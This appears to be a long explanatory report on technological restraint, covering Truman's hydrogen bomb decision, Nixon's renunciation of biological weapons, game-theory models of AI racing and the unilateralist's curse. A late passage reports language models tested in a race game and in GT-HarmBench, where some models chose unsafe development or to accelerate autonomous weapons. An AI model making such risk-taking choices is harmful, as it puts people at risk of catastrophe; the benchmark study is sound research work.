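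The order was cautiously worded. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said he had told the Commission to "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Officials were at first supposed to find out whether the bomb was feasible. The recommendation to Truman, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a policy review he ordered the same day, raised the question of whether even a feasibility study would prejudge more fundamental decisions. But Acheson had already removed a paragraph leaving the decision on development for later, as a concession to Johnson. In early March, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

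### The option nobody studied

Bundy believed that Truman chose correctly between the two courses put to him, but that he should have had a third. Fermi and Rabi's proposal could have become a ban on thermonuclear tests that allowed theoretical work to continue. Neither side could have been sure of having the weapon without testing it, and the equipment that had detected the Soviet atomic test could have detected a violation. Bundy claimed only that nobody in Washington examined the idea, not that Stalin would have agreed to it.

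Bundy blamed secrecy for much of this. Even George Kennan, who led policy planning at the State Department, did not know how many atomic bombs the country had. The committee's members kept their advice secret and did not lobby for it, which Rabi later regretted. Oppenheimer warned Kennan that any arms control plan less binding than the existing American proposal would be too controversial to be approved in time. Bundy also suspected that disgust at the other side's lobbying had hardened Oppenheimer's views. On 21 October, Oppenheimer had still thought that exploring the Super was unavoidable.

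A second attempt in 1952 also failed. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, privately urged Acheson to put off the first test, because a ban would be far more useful before either country had the weapon. A State Department panel chaired by Oppenheimer gave similar advice, but the test went ahead on schedule.

In 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges. Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing board, considered that charge irrelevant, but he also wanted advisers to be genuinely convinced that the country needed "the strongest possible offensive capabilities". After Oppenheimer lost his clearance, government scientists had reason to fear for their careers if they recommended a halt.

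### What the Soviets were doing

The Soviet programme began well before Truman's decision, as the physicist German Goncharov describes in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996). In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American bomb and was spying for Moscow, handed over a detailed description of American ideas for the Super. Soviet leaders took it as evidence that the Americans might be making major advances. On 10 June they ordered their weapons laboratory to investigate whether a hydrogen bomb was possible.

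That summer Andrei Sakharov, later famous as a dissident, joined a group of physicists working on the problem. Within months he had produced his own design, which alternated layers of uranium and deuterium. His group was not authorised to use the stolen documents. The design became the basis of the Soviet test of 1953, so the Soviets could have built a powerful weapon of this kind without the example of a successful American test.

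Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, from building the hydrogen bomb. He thought they would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a weakness to exploit. As a physicist, Sakharov took no part in the leaders' decisions. He also had a personal reason to believe the bomb was inevitable. According to AIP's *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he remained convinced all his life that his weapons work had been necessary. But the order of June 1948 supports his view of Stalin and Beria.

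American decisions may still have affected the pace of Soviet work. Goncharov reports that Beria refrained from new administrative decisions on the hydrogen bomb from a conference in June 1949 until 31 January 1950, the day of Truman's announcement. According to his *Thermonuclear Milestones*, a high-level Soviet committee was discussing how to advance the work within four days, and on 26 February the government approved a programme to design and build the weapon. The dates do not prove that Truman's announcement was the cause. The Soviets had tested their atomic bomb in the meantime, which freed people for other work, and the laboratory had started recruiting more theorists in December. However, the order of 1948 had also followed news of American research. Soviet leaders were unlikely to stop, but they paid close attention to what the Americans did.

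### Would waiting have been dangerous?

Herbert York, the first director of Livermore, America's second nuclear weapons laboratory, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. His argument depends on the order of the tests.

| Date | Country | What was tested | Explosive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first true hydrogen bomb design, too heavy to be a practical weapon | 10 megatons |
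| November 1952 | United States | "King", a very large fission bomb | 500 kilotons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Sakharov's layered design, partly fusion | About 400 kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", a hydrogen bomb adaptable for aircraft | 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb | A few megatons |

In a true hydrogen bomb, a small fission explosion can set off a fusion explosion of any size. Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out how to do this in early 1951. The Soviet bomb of 1953 did not work this way, and its design could not reach the power of Mike, the American test of 1952.

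In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), York assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and tested their layered bomb on schedule in August 1953. By then the United States would have had the King bomb, which was at least as powerful. The Soviet test would have alarmed Washington into starting a crash programme. The Americans had actually taken about 33 months from Truman's order to the Mike test, and the same interval after August 1953 would have ended in the spring of 1956. York thought they would probably have been quicker because of better computers and results from boosted-bomb tests. He estimated that they would have succeeded between September 1955 and April 1956.

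In the worst case York considered plausible, the Soviets would still have tested their true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, and the two countries would have been roughly level. He thought a later Soviet test was more likely, because Soviet scientists had in fact learned from the Mike test that a much better design existed, and might have found clues to it in the fallout. Without Mike, he expected them to need until 1957 or 1958, by which time the Americans would have tested theirs.

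A few months' difference either way would have mattered little, because it usually takes years to get from a successful test to a large arsenal. The United States also had a big lead in atomic bombs, with about 3,000 nuclear weapons in 1955 to the Soviet Union's 200 or so. At best, a delay might have lasted until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power, whom York considered more interested in arms control than their predecessors. He put the chance that they would have stopped the bomb at much less than even, but thought that chance was worth a small risk.

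York and Sakharov can both be right. Sakharov claimed that the Soviets would have gone ahead whatever the Americans did. York accepted this for the sake of argument, but showed that the United States could have waited to see whether the Soviets did so and still caught up. The answer to "Can the Russians do it?" was therefore not enough to decide the matter, because Truman also needed to know how soon the United States would find out and how long it would take to respond.

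York's account of what might have happened is still guesswork. Teller and Ulam had their idea during the final calculations for a 1951 test that was part of the American response to the Soviet atomic bomb. Without that work, they or someone else might have taken longer to find it. York also knew how the Soviet tests had turned out, while Truman had to allow for an earlier Soviet breakthrough. Bundy found the technical argument persuasive but thought York had neglected politics. A president who had renounced the hydrogen bomb and then seen the Soviets apparently get ahead would have suffered severe political damage, even if the country had been safe.

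### Nixon gives up biological weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War, and by the late 1960s it had stocks of anthrax, tularaemia and other agents. The programme attracted little public attention until 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah after a trial of nerve gas, a chemical weapon. The use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam brought more criticism. In spring 1969 Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons, and the White House ordered one in May.

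The State Department, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others contributed to the review. The President's Science Advisory Committee did its own study and recommended ending the offensive biological programme. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had signed the 1949 annex against ever building the Super. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew the national security adviser Henry Kissinger, also argued for renouncing biological weapons.

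Most of the reviewers saw little military value in the weapons. Infected soldiers might keep fighting for days before they fell ill, a change in the wind could carry the agent to the wrong place, and stocks deteriorated in storage. The United States could already threaten a nuclear response to a biological attack. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some capacity to retaliate in kind, but Laird sided with those who wanted to end the programme.

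The weapons could still work. In trials in the Pacific during the 1960s, clouds of live agent had infected monkeys far downwind. Meselson argued that a country with nuclear weapons had nothing to gain from pioneering a cheap means of mass killing that poorer countries could copy.

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. He did not make this conditional on what other countries did. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Army destroyed the stocks over the next few years, and part of its main biological weapons centre, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a cancer laboratory. Nixon had followed expert advice to stop, and the halt to the weapons programme lasted, though defensive research on dangerous pathogens continued.

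### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union had insisted that any ban cover chemical weapons too, but dropped that demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification.

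The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspectors would have struggled to identify violations anyway, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Western governments accepted the weak terms partly because they thought the weapons were worth so little that cheating would hardly matter.

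The Soviet leadership still saw value in biological weapons. It had run a weapons programme for decades, and expanded it after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Leading Soviet biologists had argued that the new molecular biology could produce better weapons. Around 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines but also developed weapons. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths officials blamed on contaminated meat.

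Western intelligence agencies suspected violations but did not grasp the scale of the programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Biopreparat's deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, who later called himself Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992 and described the work in detail. That year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had continued in violation of the convention. Alibekov said that he and his colleagues had been sure the Americans were cheating too, and that he changed his mind only after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991. Sakharov had expected Stalin to distrust American restraint in much the same way.

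### What the renunciation achieved

Nixon's decision ended the American programme and made the convention easier to negotiate. More than 180 countries have since joined, and no government openly claims to have biological weapons. The Soviet Union tried to hide its programme, which suggests that it expected exposure to harm it. But it is difficult to tell how much of other countries' restraint comes from the norm against biological weapons and how much from most armies' low opinion of them. Iraq, which had signed the convention but not yet ratified it, built biological weapons in the 1980s.

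The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme for two decades after Nixon unilaterally renounced the American one. Advocates of the race argument can fairly cite this against Bill Joy's use of Nixon's decision as a precedent. But the balance of military power hardly changed. Keeping the American weapons would have done little to protect anyone from the Soviet ones, because vaccines, drugs and the threat of nuclear retaliation did not depend on having an offensive programme.

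The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but outsiders had no reliable way to check compliance, so the Soviets could cheat for a long time. A thermonuclear test would have been much easier to detect, as later treaties on nuclear testing assumed. Fermi and Rabi had proposed a pledge that other countries could have checked from a distance, but the United States never offered it.

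Both cases come from a single rivalry, and in both the United States already had a large nuclear arsenal. A country or company without such a reserve might lose much more by waiting. Stopping most of the research that panels review would mean giving up medicines or profits, but neither of these weapons had any civilian use. Historians know these cases well partly because the decisions were famous, and less famous ones might have turned out differently.

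American officials were inconsistent in judging their rivals' weapons programmes. During the Second World War they overestimated Germany's work on an atomic bomb. In 1949 they correctly assumed that the Soviets were working on a hydrogen bomb, but in the 1970s they underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme.

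## Models of why actors proceed when all would prefer to stop

Truman's choice over the hydrogen bomb depended on what he expected the Soviets to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, starts from what each rival would gain or lose under every combination of decisions.

### Two rivals who can stop or proceed

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, describes a simple arms race in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She supposes that building a weapon costs one unit, and that a country with more weapons than its rival takes everything the rival has, worth ten units. In the table, A's result comes first and B's second.

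| | B stops | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A proceeds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B stops, A gets 9 by proceeding and 0 by stopping. If B proceeds, A loses 1 by proceeding and 10 by stopping. A therefore does better to proceed whatever B does, and B can reason the same way about A. Both end up with −1, although both would have got 0 if they had both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither side can rely much on the other's promise to stop, because each gains by breaking it.

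Grace then supposes that if anyone proceeds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which both sides lose their ten units. Averaging over disaster and survival gives a different table.

| | B stops | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A proceeds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A now wants to do whatever B does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Each side will stop if it is confident enough that the other will, and with these numbers A needs to be at least 80 per cent sure. That is a lot of confidence to have in a rival, but once both sides have it, neither gains by cheating.

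Which game the rivals are in depends on the chance of disaster. With Grace's other numbers unchanged, they face a prisoner's dilemma if that chance is below 45 per cent and a stag hunt if it is between 45 and 90 per cent. Above 90 per cent, neither would proceed even if the other did. Grace calls the extreme case, in which building means certain destruction, a suicide race. Mirror life is close to this case because it would be useless as a defence.

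Proceeding is more attractive when the prize for being first is bigger or when a rival would use victory badly. A country that could detect a rival's work early and catch up has less to fear from waiting, so inspections can change the payoffs as well as expose cheating.

Expert panels estimate the chance of disaster, so even a panel with no formal power could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt if it convinced both rivals that the chance was high enough.

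### Is AI development a race?

Several writers treat AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". Under this formula, a country that slows down for safety while its rival continues loses security. But the formula has no term for a disaster that would hurt both countries, so it cannot show that racing is wise when such a disaster is likely. The paper justifies the omission by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control over AI is a later one.

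*Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the same dilemma to people who favor racing, then disputes it. It argues that they may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues against the assumption that each side would rather build the technology whatever the other does.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, one of them ahead, choosing between racing and a moratorium. A country that races lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.85 and improves its chance of winning, but only slightly if the technology is so unpredictable that luck mostly decides the winner. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is near zero, coming second is almost as good as coming first, and a country has little reason to give up safety. The paper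 argues that self-interest could lead both countries to a moratorium.

Grace thinks nobody has shown that AI development is an arms race. She disputes the argument, which she described in Time, that if a careful laboratory pauses, a more reckless one may end up deciding everyone's future. Her friends defend it by saying that the rival will build AI anyway, that there is some chance of surviving, and that the future would go a little better under their own side's control. They conclude that with so much at stake, even a small chance of improving the result would justify racing. Grace replies that a developer could work on safety instead, which would help whoever wins, and that people in other countries might use great power about as well as her compatriots. Her friends answer that the rival may ignore the safety research or make foolish values permanent.

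To test such intuitions, she built a spreadsheet in which two developers divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, AI built without safety work has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into speed and would make somewhat worse use of victory. In the model, the other developer should still put all its effort into safety, even though this cuts its chance of finishing first from 50 per cent to zero. Half of its safety work benefits the rival, and a fairly safe victory for the rival is better than an unsafe victory of its own.

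That half matters because a rival who ignored the research would get no benefit from it, which could change the answer. Grace says her models probably aren't very good, but she uses them to show that the best speed depends on numbers nobody knows.

In the later essay *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) also objects to treating other people's haste as proof that hurrying is worthwhile. She imagines cities rushing to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do the same. The horses might hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city cannot tell which by watching its neighbours pull one in. If everyone is mistaken about the prize, better information might stop them, whereas in a true prisoner's dilemma it would not.

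Another of her objections concerns the word "we". When Americans say they would slow down if China did, they imply that China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect them to agree. Someone who can find no good move for the United States might still find one for another country, and could talk to people there.

### How racing erodes caution

Most developers have more choices than stopping or proceeding at full speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that decide how careful to be while competing to build the first powerful AI.

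Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. Here e is the level of enmity, and when it equals 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

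Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and that victory is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

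*s* = µ/(*en*)

or at complete safety if µ is at least *en*. Extra teams lower the safety level because each team is less likely to be the one whose AI causes the disaster, so it loses less by cutting precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. With µ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

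| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own capability, or everyone's, than when they know neither. A team that knows only its own capability cuts precautions if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be careful and still win only if it is far enough ahead of the second team, so a close race is dangerous. The other patterns in the table have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. And when both enmity and µ are low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only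 their own.

The result about information is a problem for proposals that panels publish comparisons of rival programmes. But secrecy also makes trust and agreements harder, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. They favor lowering enmity through joint projects and shared aims, and merging teams to reduce their number.

No team in this model can decide not to build. Complete safety also guarantees success and only slows a team down. The model can therefore explain why competitors cut corners, but it is of little use for technologies that no amount of care would make safe.

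### The unilateralist's curse

Rivalry is not necessary for too many actors to proceed. Imagine that 20 laboratories could each run an experiment that is in fact too dangerous. All of them want only what is best for the world. Each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the experiment safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all 20 get it right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one runs the experiment is

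1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

It would be 23 per cent with five laboratories and 92 per cent with 50. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this tendency the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

In one model, each actor's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful by an amount equal to the typical error, one actor has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking it beneficial. With four actors, the chance that at least one thinks so is about 50 per cent.

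The introduction of rabbits to Australia fits the model well. Many people could have released them, but in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin brought in a dozen or two for hunting, thinking they could do little harm. They multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. The case of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, is more complicated. He realised in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out he thought the Germans were probably working on one, so he confided in colleagues and helped to start the British project. He later left the American bomb project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

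Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. Actors can share their evidence and reasoning. They can also allow for the curse in their own judgement, by asking what it would mean if they were the only one who wanted to proceed. In one version of the model, an actor doing this should go ahead only if the apparent benefit exceeds about half the typical error when there are two actors, or the full typical error when there are four. Finally, actors can defer to a group decision even if they still disagree with it. Had the 20 laboratories taken a majority vote, the chance of a wrong decision would have been less than one in a billion.

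Bostrom and his colleagues treat the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting as an example of a group decision. Expert panels can also produce one if everyone able to run the experiment accepts their advice. He Jiankui did not accept such advice on editing human embryos, and his decision alone was enough for the experiment to go ahead.

The 64 per cent figure holds only if the laboratories make mistakes independently, but scientists read the same papers and often share the same blind spots. If the laboratories always made the same mistakes, the chance of the experiment going ahead would be 5 per cent, however many laboratories there were. A majority vote would then be no more reliable than one laboratory's opinion.

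The curse can also work against good research. If each of 20 committees could veto a safe experiment, and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, they would block it 64 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the veto in the United Nations Security Council.

Bostrom's group admits that history does not clearly support its advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably disapproved. Many advances came from people whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. Bostrom's group replies that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that earlier scholars may have been too obedient for other reasons. Most admired mavericks also risked failures that others could survive,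 so their record is a poor guide to experiments that might kill millions.

### How much time one actor can buy

An actor who stops alone may delay a technology without preventing it. Suppose three rivals each have a constant success rate of 0.1 a year. Their combined rate is 0.3, so the first success comes after an average of 1/0.3, or 3.3, years. If one stops, the combined rate falls to 0.2 and the average wait rises to five years, but the chance of a success within ten years falls only from 95 to 86 per cent.

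The number of rivals makes a big difference. If there were two and one stopped, the average wait would double from five years to ten. If there were ten, it would rise from a year to about a year and 40 days. Other changes can enlarge the delay, cancel it or reverse it:

| What happens | Average wait for the first success |
|---|---|
| All three rivals continue | 3.3 years |
| One stops | 5 years |
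| One stops and another copies it | 10 years |
| One stops and both others copy it | No success |
| One stops and the others each speed up to 0.15 a year | 3.3 years |
| One stops and the others each speed up to 0.2 a year | 2.5 years |

When a company stops, its rivals might speed up by hiring its staff and attracting its investors, or slow down if they had been relying on its discoveries. A leader's decision usually matters more than a follower's, even if nobody copies it. If the leader's success rate is 0.2 per year and two followers have rates of 0.05 each, the leader's withdrawal raises the average wait for the first success from 3.3 years to ten.

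Success rates also seldom stay constant. Computers get cheaper and knowledge accumulates, so the remaining rivals may speed up, which would make the delay shorter than calculated. If every team is stuck on the same obstacle, one team's withdrawal may make little difference.

Stopping also affects who succeeds first. If three companies are equally likely to win, and the careful one would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster while the two careless ones would each have a 20 per cent chance, the overall risk is 15 per cent. If the careful company withdraws, the risk rises to 20 per cent. The 20 months gained would then reduce the danger only if somebody used them to bring the others' risk below 15 per cent. This is the strongest argument that unilateral restraint does harm, but it weakens if the careful company is only slightly more careful than its rivals, or if its presence makes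 them hurry.

### Does every possible technology arrive eventually?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, discussed in *Superintelligence* (2014), holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If that is right, any lesser halt will be temporary.

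The conjecture does not specify when technologies will arrive or in what order. A vaccine that comes before an engineered virus is much more useful than one that comes after. Bostrom has argued for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so he does not think that eventual arrival makes delay pointless.

Grace doubts that economic forces push technology forward as powerfully as people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She also lists valuable technologies that societies have slowed for safety or ethical reasons. These examples don't refute the conjecture, since penicillin did arrive. But people died during those 11 years who might otherwise have lived, and a similar delay to a dangerous technology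 could be just as important.

Coordination does not always need a treaty, either. Grace points out that almost nobody eats sand, because nobody wants to. If an AI system would kill its makers, spreading that knowledge might be enough to stop most of them. But a few people would still misjudge the danger, and the unilateralist's curse shows why a few may be enough for the system to be built anyway.

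### Experiments with people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race. They paired about 340 people recruited online, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff, whatever the other player did.

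A race lasted nine rounds on average, and players did not know when it would end. The company in front won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they tied. But a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

Two players who always chose Safe would earn about 59 units each. If both always chose Unsafe, each would expect to earn about 61 in the 10 per cent version, 27 in the 60 per cent version and 7 in the 90 per cent version. The two riskier versions therefore resemble a situation in which both players would prefer restraint, but in the 10 per cent version they have little reason to prefer it.

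Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no significant difference. A separate test of people's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. Looking for other explanations, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. They also concluded that players took more risks when behind and fewer when ahead.

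The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance. The second finding is less secure than the first, because the effect of being ahead was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first-round choice. The data also cannot show that one player's choice caused the other's. Still, people who respond to a rival's last move might also respond to restraint, as an actor who stops first hopes they will.

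The setback affected only the player who took the risk. In a real catastrophe, strangers would suffer as well, so the experiment leaves out an important reason for both guilt and regulation. It also did not allow players to leave the race.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. Most of the models kept to a few patterns of play, whereas people used many. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's play, however, fitted no common pattern.

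The researchers also ran races with three to five players. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, although *Racing to the Precipice* might lead a reader to expect that it would. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33 per cent) than when it was leading (20 per cent). But when the prompt described its company's executive as fond of risk, it took more risks when leading than when last.

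Such choices probably do not reveal much strategy. When Pham and colleagues tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. That test does not show how well the seven other models understood the game, but it is a reason not to assume that their moves were reasoned decisions. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios based on classic games, a defence minister must choose whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their development. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit, but neither answer is evidence of what a real minister would do.

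Laboratory tests of the unilateralist's curse seem to be scarce, if any exist. A useful test would give several people slightly different evidence about a shared gamble, let any one of them take it for the whole group, and measure whether talking or voting first reduced the number of bad gambles taken.

### The missing payoffs

Grace acknowledges that she made up her numbers, and small changes to them can reverse the advice. In her game, each side loses ten units in a disaster, no more than it would by losing the race. If a disaster takes 100 units from each side instead, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of disaster reaches about 8 per cent rather than 45. Grace cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. Two governments could accept that estimate and still disagree about which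 game they were in if one thought extinction far worse than defeat and the other thought them nearly equal.

Rivals also act on their beliefs about each other, which may be wrong, as American beliefs about German and Soviet weapons sometimes were. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is determined to proceed will proceed too, even in a stag hunt, and the rival will take this as confirming its own fears.

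The people who run countries and companies may gain money or a place in history by being first, while most of the people at risk gain much less. A model that gives each country or company a single payoff leaves out this difference. The heads of two laboratories can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even if the public in each country would be better off if its own laboratory stopped, whatever the other did.

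## Counts of abandoned technologies and the effects of national bans

Game theory cannot show how often people choose not to build powerful or lucrative technologies, so several researchers have collected examples. Such cases would be rare if rivalry and profit always pushed technology forward. Other researchers have measured what happens to a field when one country restricts it and others do not.

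### Maas's list of paths not taken

Matthijs Maas, who studies law and the governance of AI, describes more than 20 cases of delay or abandonment in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). They come from a larger collection that he was still assembling, and he calls them candidates. He does not explain how he searched for them. He gives six causes of long delays:

- Nobody noticed an easy improvement. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle, which carries thread across a loom, appeared in 1733.
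- Inventors misjudged the law. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.
- Buyers had other tastes. Electric cars held as much of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s. Maas says they lost out because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better for touring.
- A government forbade the technology. His example is a 250-year ban on firearms under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns.
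- Officials fought one another. This held up India's nuclear weapons and the first Soviet intercontinental missiles.
- Earlier choices had drawn money elsewhere. Neural networks, the basis of modern AI, may have lost decades because early funding and hardware favored a different approach.

Most of the technologies that were deliberately abandoned were military. Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never got past the design stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early version of the internet. Governments also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered.

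According to Maas, many people at the time thought technologies like these were inevitable. In 1963, for example, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because they remember the weapons that exist and the treaties that failed but hear little about the machines that were never built. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if they had thought it might.

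### Why the cases do not add up to a rate

Some abandoned technologies really did not work, or something better replaced them. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on Maas's essay, doubted that masculinity had much to do with the decline of electric cars. He thought the effect was far too weak, given how much batteries have improved since. Another of Maas's examples is Project Westford, in which the United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The needles worked, but communications satellites soon made them unnecessary. Historians also dispute how far the Tokugawa ban went, since Japanese villagers kept many guns for hunting and for scaring animals off their crops.

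Maas accepts that people abandoned some technologies because they expected them to fail, cost too much or duplicate something else, and others because of political instability and infighting. He finds real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". Those cases are the most relevant to expert panels that warn of danger, which get little support from examples such as the flying shuttle.

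There is also no agreed total against which to compare the number of abandoned technologies. To work out how often people hold back, a historian would need to count the comparable technologies they could have pursued and decide whether an engineer's sketch counts as much as a programme that employed thousands. Nuclear weapons programmes come closest to providing such a total, and governments gave up most of them. But each decision to stop affected only one country, and nuclear weapons exist anyway. People can therefore cite the same record to argue that most governments resist the bomb or that nobody could prevent it.

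Maas points out that restraint can look rarer than it is, because an organisation may consider a technology and drop it without leaving a public record. Secret work can also make restraint look more common than it is. For most of the 1970s and 1980s, a researcher relying on official statements would have listed the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons, although it was still developing them in secret.

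### Three temptations resisted

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, uses a narrower definition. It counts a case only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. This rules out most commercial flops. The group finds cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, then picks promising ones to study. Because the cases are selected this way, they can show that resistance happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

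Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher there, has studied three cases. The estimates of what people gave up come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main source of resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups, who opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition that grew into national movements |
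| Human challenge trials of Covid-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives in all | Ethics boards that review medical research |

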